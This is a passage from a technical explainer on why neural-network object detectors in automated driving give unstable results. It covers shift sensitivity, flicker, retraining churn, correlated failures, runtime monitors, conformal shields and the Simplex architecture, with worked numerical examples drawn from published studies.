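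The textbook remedy is to blur before subsampling, which spreads each response over its neighbours. Azulay and Weiss show with a small calculation why this isn't enough. Their example compares a row of seven responses that has a single 1 in the middle with the same row moved one place to the left. Blurring turns them into 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0. Keeping every second value leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so the total no longer depends on the shift. But networks also contain steps that suppress weak responses, and if such a step removes everything below 5, the first row adds up to 0 and the second to 6, so the total depends on the shift again. Networks with added blurring still changed their answer for about 15 per cent of the shrunken photographs.

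Training on shifted copies of each picture makes a network's answers more stable mainly for pictures similar to those in the training set. Photographers tend to put a dog's face in the middle and fill the frame with it, so networks learn to ignore small shifts of large, central dogs. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the test photographs most similar to the training set, but it changed the answer nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least similar. If the training set contains few distant pedestrians at the edge of the frame, a network's answers are therefore likely to be less stable for them than for large pedestrians in the centre.

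A small change inside the network can change its answer. With ordinary crops, the score of the top class moved by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average, which is more than enough to take a detection from 0.51 to 0.49 when the threshold is 0.5. The same thing happens between classes when "pedestrian" and "cyclist" have nearly equal scores. The pictures on which two answers tie form what researchers call a decision boundary, and the answer for any picture close to one can flip. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would stabilize the detection of the man who scores 0.5, but objects that score around 0.4 would then be detected inconsistently.

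Attackers can also compute tiny alterations that make a network give a wrong answer, but a camera's picture shifts by a pixel in ordinary use, without an attacker.

### Are newer networks steadier?

Many vision systems now use transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them. Some engineers start from large pretrained models, which have already been trained on enormous collections of pictures, and adapt them to a task. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested two of these models, DINOv2 and open-CLIP, alongside several convolutional networks. To imitate a slight turn of the camera, they shifted each picture so that a column of pixels left on one side and a new column entered on the other. The table shows how often the output changed on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

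| Network | Label changes, random one-pixel shift | Label changes, worst one-pixel shift | Closest match changes, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, an older convolutional network | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |

The last column concerns the list of numbers into which a network converts a picture before classifying it. Shifman and Weiss checked whether a picture's closest match by these numbers, among 1,300 others of the same kind of object, changed. Their headline figure of about 40 per cent comes from this measure. It overstates the problem, because among 1,300 pictures of golf balls a very small change in the numbers can make a different one the closest match. Changes in the label are more relevant to a car. On that measure DINOv2 is about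 twice as steady as ResNet50, but a random shift of one pixel still changes about one in forty of its labels. Open-CLIP is no steadier than ResNet50, despite its huge training set.

Better designs can remove most of the effect. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) started with two sizes of a transformer that gave the same answer for 84 and 91 per cent of photographs after a random shift. They filtered out fine detail before every subsampling step, treated the steps that suppress weak responses in a similar way, and chose a method of comparing patches that shifts don't disturb. Both networks then gave the same answer more than 99 per cent of the time, with almost the same accuracy as before, but training the larger one took 487 hours instead of 69. Those tests used cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves the picture on one side reappears on the other, which doesn't happen with a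 real camera. Under more realistic shifts, the redesigned network was steadier than its rivals but not perfectly steady.

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed rule selects a crop of the picture, usually the same one even after the picture has shifted, and the network processes only that crop. With DINOv2, this reduced the rate of label changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6 to 1.3 per cent, but lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 82.7 per cent.

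These experiments used classifiers, which name a picture's main subject. A detector also has to place a box, and the box should move with the object. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) tested three detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with boxed objects. They placed each image at four positions no more than a pixel apart, then calculated average precision twice, using the best position for every image and then the worst. One detector scored 62.1 per cent with the best positions and 55.7 per cent with the worst. Across the three detectors, the gap ranged from 5.1 to 8.1 points, about as large as the differences between detectors. No real drive would produce the worst position in every image, so the gap is an upper limit on the effect, not a typical case. Blurring before subsampling reduced the gap by about 30 per cent in the two detectors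 they retrained.

### Detections that flicker in video

In video, instability appears as flicker, where the detector misses an object for a frame or two while it is still in view. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, searched for frames in which an object's score dipped but was high just before and after. They ran three detectors on 73 videos, which gave 8,140 frames to check, and found 264 to 367 such dips per detector.

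They then inspected every one. Most had a visible cause, such as motion blur or something passing in front of the object. But 61 to 75 per detector came from the way the detectors use a fixed set of template boxes, called anchors. Each anchor handles objects that overlap it well, so as a cyclist approaches and looks larger, a bigger anchor takes over from a smaller one. In training, an anchor that overlapped an object by 0.501 counted as a match, while one at 0.499 did not, so neither anchor learned to give high scores near the handover. Hosoya and colleagues checked this by enlarging or shifting a frame in small steps and watching the score fall where the anchors swapped.

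Hosoya and colleagues replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual weight and retrained the detectors. Dips at the handover fell from 73 to 11, from 61 to 14 and from 75 to 19 in the three detectors, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Engineers who know how a detector works inside can therefore find and repair the cause of some changes that look random. A carmaker with a sealed unit from a supplier could not have made this repair. Even Hosoya and colleagues could not explain about 30 dips per detector.

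Flicker barely affects ordinary accuracy measures, because it occurs in only a few per cent of frames. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) therefore proposed separate measures for interrupted tracks and for boxes that jitter around an object. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) counts the objects that a detector finds in one frame but misses in a neighbouring one.

Recent systems of quite different designs still flicker. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) describes a pedestrian walking behind roadside plants. One system loses the pedestrian in frames 7 and 9, and another, which uses information from earlier frames, still loses the pedestrian in frame 8. In an example from *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), a lane divider suddenly disappears from the map that a network draws as the car drives, leaving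 the planner unable to decide between changing lanes and going straight.

In *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, Jamwal (2026) measured a similar effect in drone images, using a network that labels every pixel as road, building, tree and so on. Between one sampled frame and the next, 30 per cent of the pixels changed label. Much of that could have come from the drone's movement, so Jamwal used depth and position data to match each spot in the scene across frames. After this correction, 26 per cent still changed. The test was small, with 20 frames from each of five scenes, and in three of the scenes only about 5 per cent of the picture had usable depth data.

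A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. *Albireo* (2026) describes a system that retains a recently confident detection for at most two missed frames. In trials with limits of five or eight frames, accuracy fell because boxes remained after they should have disappeared. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) steadies the labels of traffic signs with a memory of five classifications, and locks a label once there is enough evidence for it. However, a wrong label, once locked, also takes strong evidence to change.

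Whether flicker is dangerous depends on how long each gap lasts. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses the case of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the vehicle in one frame out of ten and the misses were independent, the chance of missing any given fourteen frames in a row would be 0.1¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so whatever caused one miss is often still there in the next frame. A detector that misses every vehicle in one frame out of ten has the same average miss rate as one that misses one vehicle in ten for the whole approach. Tracking through the gaps helps only in the first case. Labels can also change while the object stays in view, as they did repeatedly before one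 crash on a public road.

### Relying on the background

Detectors also use an object's surroundings, because in training pictures boats are usually on water and pedestrians on pavements. A cue that predicts the right label in training but isn't part of the object is called a shortcut. Shortcuts can fail, for example when a pedestrian is crossing a motorway.

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) took COCO photographs with only one labelled object, cut the object out and placed it on other natural backgrounds that had no detectable objects. They tested five detectors, including recent ones such as YOLO26 and RF-DETR. The number of misses per image rose by 90 per cent for the least affected detector and by 227 per cent for the most affected, while false alarms fell by 33 to 61 per cent. The detectors mostly stopped reporting the objects and seldom mistook them for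 something else.

Zlotnikov and colleagues found that scores below the threshold, like the 0.42 for the man at dusk, did not explain most of the misses. The evidence suggested that the detectors often formed no usable candidate box for the missed objects. Without a candidate box, an object has no score, so lowering the threshold can't recover it and a monitor for low scores can't detect the miss.

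These percentages are increases over each detector's original number of misses, so they don't show what share of objects it missed. An object pasted onto a new background can also look odd for reasons unrelated to the scene. To check this, the researchers ranked 36,335 objects in unaltered photographs by how commonly that kind of object appears in that kind of place, and reported that detection depended on context there too. Detection was best at middling levels of familiarity and got worse towards both extremes. Training on pictures with altered surroundings improved results on both the original and the altered images, but recovered only part of the detectors' lost performance.

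### Training the same network twice

In the experiments so far, the network stayed fixed and the picture changed. A team that retrains the dusk detector with the same images, labels and settings will normally get a different network. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) attributes this to random starting weights, random batches of images, and variation from data preparation and even hardware. The resulting networks can give very different predictions for the same example. Researchers have met this problem in many fields. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites work on it in medical imaging and materials science, as well as a 2020 analysis of training variance for software engineers by Pham, Qian and colleagues.

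A team can record and fix the random choices in training so that the same run produces the same network, but a tiny change to the starting weights can still produce a different one. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each setting, letting one source of randomness vary at a time, and found that every source produced a similar amount of variation. The networks varied about as much when they removed all the randomness and made an extremely small change to a single starting weight, a different one in each network. By their calculation, differences in final accuracy were about 260 million times as large as the change to the starting weights.

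Each training step depends on where the previous one ended, so small differences grow. A fixed seed lets a reviewer reproduce a particular network, which is useful when investigating an accident. But if the team corrects one label and retrains with the same seed, the new network can differ from the old one as much as if the seed had changed too. The team therefore can't tell from a single pair of runs what the correction did.

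This would matter less if testing could identify the best network. Often it can't, because the same data and training recipe can produce many networks that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. For example, two detectors might each miss 2 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set without snow, but one relies on the outline of the legs and the other on the contrast between a person and a grey pavement. They would perform differently once it snowed.

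In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) consider all the models whose performance is within a small margin ε of the best, and measure how often these models disagree about individual cases. They apply this to consumer services, but the definition also applies to camera systems.

### What a good average can hide

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found that repeated training runs on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, scored quite differently on a fixed test set. Yet the networks differed little in accuracy on the wider population of pictures from which the test set came. A run with an unusually good score has mostly been lucky with those test pictures. Jordan also found that errors within a run are roughly independent, so a network that gets one picture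 wrong is about as likely as networks from other runs to get another wrong. On average, then, choosing one run over another makes little difference.

That average can hide changes in which pedestrians are found. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrians. Every run finds the same 9,000, and each of the other 1,000 has an 80 per cent chance of being found in any given run. A run misses 200 people on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13. Most runs therefore have a miss rate between 1.75 and 2.25 per cent, which looks harmless. But if one run finds 800 of the 1,000 doubtful pedestrians, the next run will miss about 160 of those and find about 160 of the 200 that the first run missed. The result changes for about 320 pedestrians, although the total number missed stays almost the same.

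The 1,000 doubtful pedestrians may well have something in common that the overall rate doesn't show, such as dark coats or wheelchairs. If each car's network came from a separate training run, a fifth of the fleet would miss a given doubtful pedestrian. But a manufacturer installs the same network in every car, so either all the cars detect him or none do, and the average over many runs doesn't describe any real fleet. Jordan's main result also concerns pictures from the same population as the test set, whereas underspecified networks are most likely to disagree on something new, like the snow.

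Jordan's finding also does not show that two training runs are independent channels, because he compared errors on different pictures within one run, not two runs' errors on the same picture. In the example, the two runs miss 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40 of the same pedestrians. They would miss only 4 of the same pedestrians if everybody had the same 2 per cent chance of being missed.

A second training run can still help identify predictions that may change. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes an experiment on eight chemistry datasets in which researchers tried to predict which answers would flip after retraining. Disagreement with one extra training run predicted these flips better than a single model's uncertainty did. The method would be easy to try on pedestrian detection, although flips caused by randomness in training are only some of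 the errors that matter for a car.

### New versions and new errors

Nobody can predict the side effects of retraining a network the way an engineer could predict those of changing ε in the classical pipeline. Sculley and colleagues' 2015 rule for learned systems is that changing anything changes everything.

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95.0 to 95.5 per cent on a test set of 1,000,000 objects, reducing the number of errors from 50,000 to 45,000. The update may have fixed 5,000 errors and caused none, or it may have fixed 20,000 and caused 15,000. In the second case, a third of the new version's errors are on objects that the old version got right. Both cases produce the same accuracy figures, so the team has to compare the versions object by object to tell which one occurred.

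*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the same point with two updates that have the same net effect, though one breaks 1 case in 10 and the other 3 in 10. Researchers call a new error a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. For the update above, the rate is 15,000 divided by 950,000, or 1.6 per cent.

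New errors can do more harm than old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), citing work by Milani Fard and colleagues from 2016, warns that new errors can disrupt the processes that depend on a model. In a car, engineers may have tuned the tracker and the monitors around the old version's weaknesses. A driver who has seen the car handle a crossing a hundred times has probably stopped watching for it to fail there. The new errors may also be unevenly spread. If the million objects include 200 wheelchair users, an even spread would affect about three of them. If the errors affected 60 instead, the overall accuracy could still be 95.5 per cent.

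*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) uses the term prediction churn for predictions that change after retraining, even when the team has changed nothing. In the invented test with 10,000 pedestrians, a plain rerun produced 160 new misses, or 1.6 per cent. If a team adds dusk images and finds 15,000 new errors, which is about the same share here, it should retrain the old version several times without those images and count the new errors before attributing the 15,000 to the images.

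Other new errors occur because the update moves the decision boundaries. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* explains that a correct answer with a small margin over the next-highest class is vulnerable to slight shifts in the boundary, and that new errors are most likely when developers add classes. Softmax scores sum to 1, so a new class can lower the scores of existing ones. Suppose a man pulling a suitcase scores 0.55 for "pedestrian", and the team adds a class for riders of electric scooters. If the new class takes 0.2 of the total and the network's other outputs stay in the same proportions, his "pedestrian" score falls to 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the system no longer classifies him as a pedestrian.

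### Training that keeps the old correct answers

Yan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They add a term to the loss that rewards the new network for agreeing with the old one, above all where the old one was right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the main version of the method, which in outline is:

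loss = ordinary loss + λ × (α + β*c*) × ‖new outputs − old outputs‖².

The outputs are the network's raw numbers for each class before the softmax. The value *c* is 1 for a training example the old network classified correctly and 0 otherwise. Engineers choose λ, α and β. If α = 1 and β = 5, disagreement carries six times as much weight on an example the old network got right as on one it got wrong.

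This can work without reducing accuracy because of underspecification, which is usually a problem for safety engineers. If many networks have the same error rate, training can favour one whose errors overlap with those of the old version.

If α is above zero, the new network also learns some of the old one's mistakes, and the more strongly training enforces agreement between the two, the less the new network can improve. The penalty applies to training examples, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a pedestrian who resembles none of them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* reports that the method reduces new errors but was not designed to stop an update from making a network less robust to disturbed pictures.

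Other methods use more computing power to get steadier answers. Ensembles, which *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) names as a common choice, average the outputs of several networks. This reduces the random variation between training runs, but the car has to run every network. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* avoids this by training two networks side by side, each partly imitating the other, and then using only one. This reduced prediction churn by 35 per cent on Criteo, an online advertising dataset. The 2023 paper proposes keeping the old network alongside the new one and choosing between them for each input, based on their confidence both during training and at the end. This method again relies on doubtful confidence scores, though the paper found that combining the two kinds of confidence worked much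 better than using either alone.

A team could also set a ceiling on the new errors an update introduces. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues required the share of new errors to be zero or below a chosen limit, then relaxed this condition into an extra term in the loss. A safety engineer would prefer the strict condition, but training optimises the relaxed version, so someone still has to count the new errors afterwards.

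Researchers still find new errors after updates to image classifiers and language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* reports that no single signal reliably predicts which of a language model's answers an update will make wrong. Object detectors need their own measurements because they can get worse in ways that classifiers can't. For example, a new version may still detect a man at dusk but draw his box slightly too high, so that software which estimates distance from the position of his feet places him several metres too far away. A count of changed labels would miss this error, so before release a team has to compare the boxes from the old and new versions as well as the classes.

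## Experiments on safety patterns placed around a learned detector

### Redundant channels that fail together

Long before cars used neural networks, engineers had evidence that redundant programs fail together. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, without consulting each other, for an imaginary missile-defence system. They ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and most of the others failed very rarely. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, many times more often than independence would predict. Several students had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult geometry.

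Two vision networks may have even more in common than two students, since they often learn from the same public pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how often classifiers go wrong on the same pictures. If two networks are each right 90 per cent of the time, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The measure, κ, expresses how far their agreement exceeds chance:

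κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In an invented example, two networks are each wrong on 10 per cent of pictures, and they are right or wrong together on 94 per cent, which gives κ = 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67. Both are then wrong on 7 per cent of pictures, where independence predicts 1 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks were remarkably consistent with one another whatever their architecture, while a network and a person agreed little more than chance would predict. They tested classifiers on whole pictures, so their result gives no joint miss rate for pedestrians, but it suggests that a second camera network with a different design adds little independence.

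Sensors that work on different physical principles are a better choice, although thick fog both blocks a camera's view and scatters the beam of a lidar (a laser scanner). Measuring how often a camera and a lidar miss the same object is hard because a fleet's logs don't contain the objects that both missed. Suppose that, out of a million objects, each sensor alone reported 900 and both reported nearly all the rest. If the sensors miss objects independently, they both missed about 900 × 900 / 998,200 objects, which is fewer than one. If they share a weakness, they might both have missed 100, and the log would look the same. To find those 100, engineers need a third source, such as people who label the recordings by hand, and that source must not share the weakness either.

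A second channel also needs a rule for disagreements. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car misses an object only when both channels miss it, but it brakes for the false alarms of both. If both channels must agree before the car brakes, false alarms become rare, but the car misses an object whenever either channel does. If each channel misses 1 object in 1,000, the car can then miss up to 2 in 1,000, which is worse than with one channel alone.

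### Monitors that look for unfamiliar pictures

A runtime monitor doesn't have the correct answers, so it can't directly check whether the network is right. Many monitors instead check whether the input resembles the training data. The simplest raises an alarm when the network's highest softmax score is low. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) improved on this in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They divided the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax and altered each picture very slightly in the direction that raises its top score, which tends to raise the scores of familiar pictures more than those of unfamiliar ones. In one test on tiny photographs, with the threshold set so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures passed, the simple monitor let through 34.7 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures and the improved one let through 4.3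 per cent.

A monitor that flags 5 per cent of familiar pictures would make a car undrivable, because at ten pictures a second it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Reducing that to one an hour would require a threshold that passes all but 1 in 36,000 familiar pictures, which would let more unfamiliar ones through. The test was also fairly easy, because the unfamiliar pictures came from entirely different collections and looked much less like the training data than a man in a dark coat at dusk would.

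Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would miss many of the network's errors. Ferreira and colleagues repeat an argument by Guérin and others that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Suppose a car records 10,000 pictures, of which 500 are unfamiliar. The network gets 50 of those wrong, along with 150 of the 9,500 familiar ones. The perfect detector raises 500 alarms, of which 450 are needless, and catches 50 of the 200 errors. Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to score monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. Published rates for spotting unfamiliar pictures, including the 4.3 per cent above, don't measure this.

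The right reaction also depends on why the picture is unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network was trained without a class for dogs. Waiting for a better view won't help, because the network cannot output the correct class. If the cause is a noisy sensor, the car can clean up the signal or switch to a backup. Neither helps when a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures has to detect people in winter coats, although a detector that looks for faces might work better. If the monitor reports only that a picture is unfamiliar, the car has to choose the most cautious reaction every time.

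*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a parcel-delivery vehicle that measures the sharpness of each camera picture. If the sharpness falls below a fixed threshold, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, and only a safety driver, on board or in a control room, can release the brake. This check is easier to trust than a broader monitor because it has only one input and one threshold, so engineers can test it thoroughly. It should catch a badly smeared lens, but it will pass a sharp picture of something absent from the network's training data.

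### From an uncertainty estimate to a driving decision

Some monitors estimate the network's uncertainty from its outputs. They can use one minus the top softmax score, or the gap between the two highest scores. They can also run the network several times with some connections switched off at random and measure how much the answers vary, but this takes more computing power and adds delay. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht complain that researchers often cite safety as the reason for such estimates without explaining the connection.

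Their own account of the connection starts with engineers listing the specific faults that matter. "Missed object" is too coarse an entry, because a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle are separate faults. Similarly, a heading error of less than 5 degrees may need a different integrity level from an error of 10. Engineers then measure the share of each fault's occurrences that the uncertainty estimate reveals, which ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage, and design a reaction for when it reveals one. If the detector fails to report 1,000 pedestrians and the estimate exceeds the alarm threshold for 600 of them, coverage is 60 per cent and the other 400 still need some other protection. Coverage of missed objects may well be low, because they often seem to have no candidate box, as in Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests, and therefore no uncertainty estimate.

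In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) point out that an average failure rate can also hide the conditions in which the detector is weak. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of people in dry weather and 21 per cent in heavy rain, and it rains heavily 5 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21, or 2 per cent, which doesn't reveal the much higher rate in rain. Herd and colleagues therefore divide the operational design domain (ODD) into situations and keep a separate record for each, including how much they still don't know. For a yes-or-no outcome, their usual formula for that uncertainty is 2 / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of observations, so it is 0.2 after 8 observations and 0.02 after 98. But rain, wind and darkness, each either present or absent, already make eight situations, and every further condition doubles the number, leaving less data for each.

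Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, take the last step, from the estimate to what the vehicle does. Their example is a vehicle that follows another closely in a platoon. If both travel at speed *v*, and the follower doesn't accelerate before it reacts, the safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + *v*² / 2*b* − *v*² / 2*μg*,

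where *ρ* is the follower's reaction time, *b* its braking, *g* the acceleration of gravity, and *μ* the grip of the leading vehicle's tyres. A network estimates *μ*. The dangerous error here is to estimate the grip too low, because the leader can then stop in a shorter distance than the follower allowed for.

Suppose a vehicle follows another at 80 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared. Without a network, engineers must assume the best grip the leader could have, say *μ* = 1.0, and keep a gap of 35 metres. If a network estimates 0.6, the gap could shrink to 19 metres, but suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that this estimate is too low and the engineers accept only 1 per cent. An uncertainty supervisor, as Groß and colleagues call it, rejects the estimate and returns to 35 metres. A safety margin selector receives the uncertainty for every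 possible value of *μ* and picks the value that just meets the limit. If that value is 0.7, the vehicle keeps about 25 metres, so it still gets some benefit from the doubtful estimate.

The other two patterns adjust the acceptable uncertainty to the situation, since a rear-end collision at very low speed does less harm. Groß and colleagues concluded from their simulations that this improves performance. They also cite a warning in ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that each one qualifies for a lower safety rating. The patterns become less useful when several quantities are uncertain. If four quantities share a 1 per cent limit equally, each gets 0.25 per cent, and the vehicle falls back on worst-case values more often. Combining the uncertainties first and checking the distance itself wastes less of the allowance, but requires working out how the uncertainties combine.

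Falling back on a worst-case assumption works for tire grip but not for pedestrians. The worst case for pedestrians is that someone is always directly in front of the car, and a car designed for that case would never move.

### Acting on every state that fits the picture

Another approach is to keep several possible answers and choose an action acceptable for all of them. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tried this on a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Its network sorts each camera picture into one of 15 states (five distances from the line times three headings).

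The set of answers comes from conformal prediction. The method uses pictures that the network did not train on (here about 800) and the score the network gave to the true state in each one to find a cut-off that would have kept the true state in, for example, 95 per cent of cases. In operation, it keeps every state that scores above the cut-off. As long as new pictures come from the same source as those 800, the set contains the true state with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds even when the network's scores are poorly calibrated, as they usually are, although a poor network produces larger sets.

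The second part, called a shield, limits what the robot may do. For every state and every action (left, right or straight on), a program calculates the chance of a failure within the next few steps, assuming the best possible steering afterwards. The shield permits an action only if that chance is at most a limit λ for every state in the set. Sometimes no action qualifies. For example, if the picture fits both "far left of the line" and "far right of the line", steering left is unacceptable in one case and steering right in the other. The robot is then stuck and the run ends.

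With larger sets, the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. When Scarbro and colleagues required 95 per cent certainty, it completed its run more often than a robot whose shield relied on a single answer. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, it completed fewer runs than that robot because it was very likely to get stuck. Part of its better safety record at those settings came from stopping, which is safer for a robot on an empty taxiway than for a car in the middle lane of a motorway.

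The guarantee is also weaker than "95 per cent" suggests. Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on failures over a whole run only for a robot that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. Its chance of failure over *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, that limit is 96 per cent, so the theorem is of little use unless λ is very small. They leave the proof for a robot with a real network to future work. They had photographed the taxiway from random positions, but a shielded robot reaches some positions more often than others, so its pictures no longer come from the same distribution.

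Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a similar set of possible states but still use the network's output to drive the car. They build on perception contracts, which specify, for each true situation, a range of network outputs that keeps the controller safe. A moving car has the output but not the true situation, so they reversed the contract. They trained a second, smaller network on 5,000 pairs of true situations and outputs to take an output and sample the situations that could have produced it. The car then acts as though it were in the riskiest of those situations. If the detector puts the vehicle ahead at 30 metres and the second network's samples range from 22 to 33 metres, the car brakes as though the distance were 22 metres.

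They tested this in a driving simulator on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three steering methods, for a total of 54 scenarios. Given the true distances, the car completed all 54 safely. With a learned detector and lane finder, it completed only the nine in clear weather and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. With the correction, it completed 33 of those 45 safely, and runs with the correction took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception.

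Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true situation lay outside the sampled range. In separate test data, it lay inside the range 91.2 per cent of the time, so a car that makes ten estimates a second would miss the true situation almost once a second. Most of these misses do no harm. The steering method also seems to matter, since their results table shows that one of the three methods accounts for nine of the 12 failures and another for none, on the same roads in the same weather.

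Both methods depend on a second set of data being representative, just as the original network depended on its own data. Their task is easier in one respect, since they learn a range that contains the true value rather than the value itself. But Miao and colleagues tested in kinds of fog and rain that they could simulate in advance, and a condition nobody anticipated could mislead the detector and the corrector at the same time.

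### The Simplex architecture

None of the designs so far has a part that keeps the car safe without relying on learned estimates or data. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems, adds one. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, demonstrate it on a motorised arm that balances a pendulum upright. It has three parts:

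1. A high-performance controller, here a small neural network, normally does the balancing.
2. A safe controller, which is a standard formula from control theory, can also balance the pendulum, though only from a limited range of positions and speeds.
3. A monitor decides which of them drives the motor.

The monitor's rule is based on the safe controller alone. To estimate the region from which that controller can always recover, Nesti and colleagues fitted the largest ellipsoid they could inside it. In simulation, the safe controller recovered from every state tested along the ellipsoid's edge, which suggests that the true region is a good deal larger. They combined the angles and speeds into one number that is 0 when the pendulum stands still and upright and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The safe controller takes over when this number reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network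 only once the number has fallen below 0.1, which prevents the two from switching back and forth. When they gave the pendulum a hard push, the network made matters worse, and the safe controller took over and steadied the pendulum.

The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds, and the motor needs a command every 4. In 10,000 measurements, the network's outputs took between 0.3 and almost 4 milliseconds to arrive, so the monitor also checks that each one is fresh. The safe parts run in a separate virtual machine, where a crash or a cyber-attack on the network's software can't easily affect them. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, the monitor should predict the next position, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the region to a position from which it can't be recovered. They left this prediction out for lack of computing time, and the omission never caused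 a failure in their tests.

A pendulum is an easy case for perception because two sensors on its joints measure the angles directly, and the monitor can rely on their readings. A car has no sensor that directly measures whether a pedestrian is present, so the usual substitute is lidar. Nesti and colleagues' second demonstration, a rover in a corridor, uses safety zones based on lidar distances. The parcel vehicle of Aniculaesei and colleagues calculates the area it would need for braking from its speed and steering angle, and stops if the lidar detects anything there.

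Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which comes with a proof. A classical algorithm groups the lidar's points into clusters, without trying to tell what they are. From the geometry of the sensor, researchers worked out when the algorithm is certain to find an obstacle. It finds any obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* for which

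*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres, it is certain to find a child 1.1 metres tall at up to 100 metres, and a loose tyre lying 0.3 metres high at up to 20. That distance sets a speed limit. A car with half a second of delay and braking of 7 metres per second squared can stop within 20 metres only if it drives at less than about 49 km/h. Below that speed, if the learned detector misses the tyre, the lidar checker will find it in time and stop the car.

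To test the design, Bansal and colleagues recorded the commands of a learned driving system on an empty simulated road and then replayed them with an obstacle present, so that the car behaved as if its detector had missed the obstacle. They ran each combination ten times, in daylight and clear weather.

| System | Collisions per run, obstacle in the car's lane | Runs completed, obstacle in the car's lane | Runs completed, obstacle in the next lane |
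|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 | 0% | 70% |

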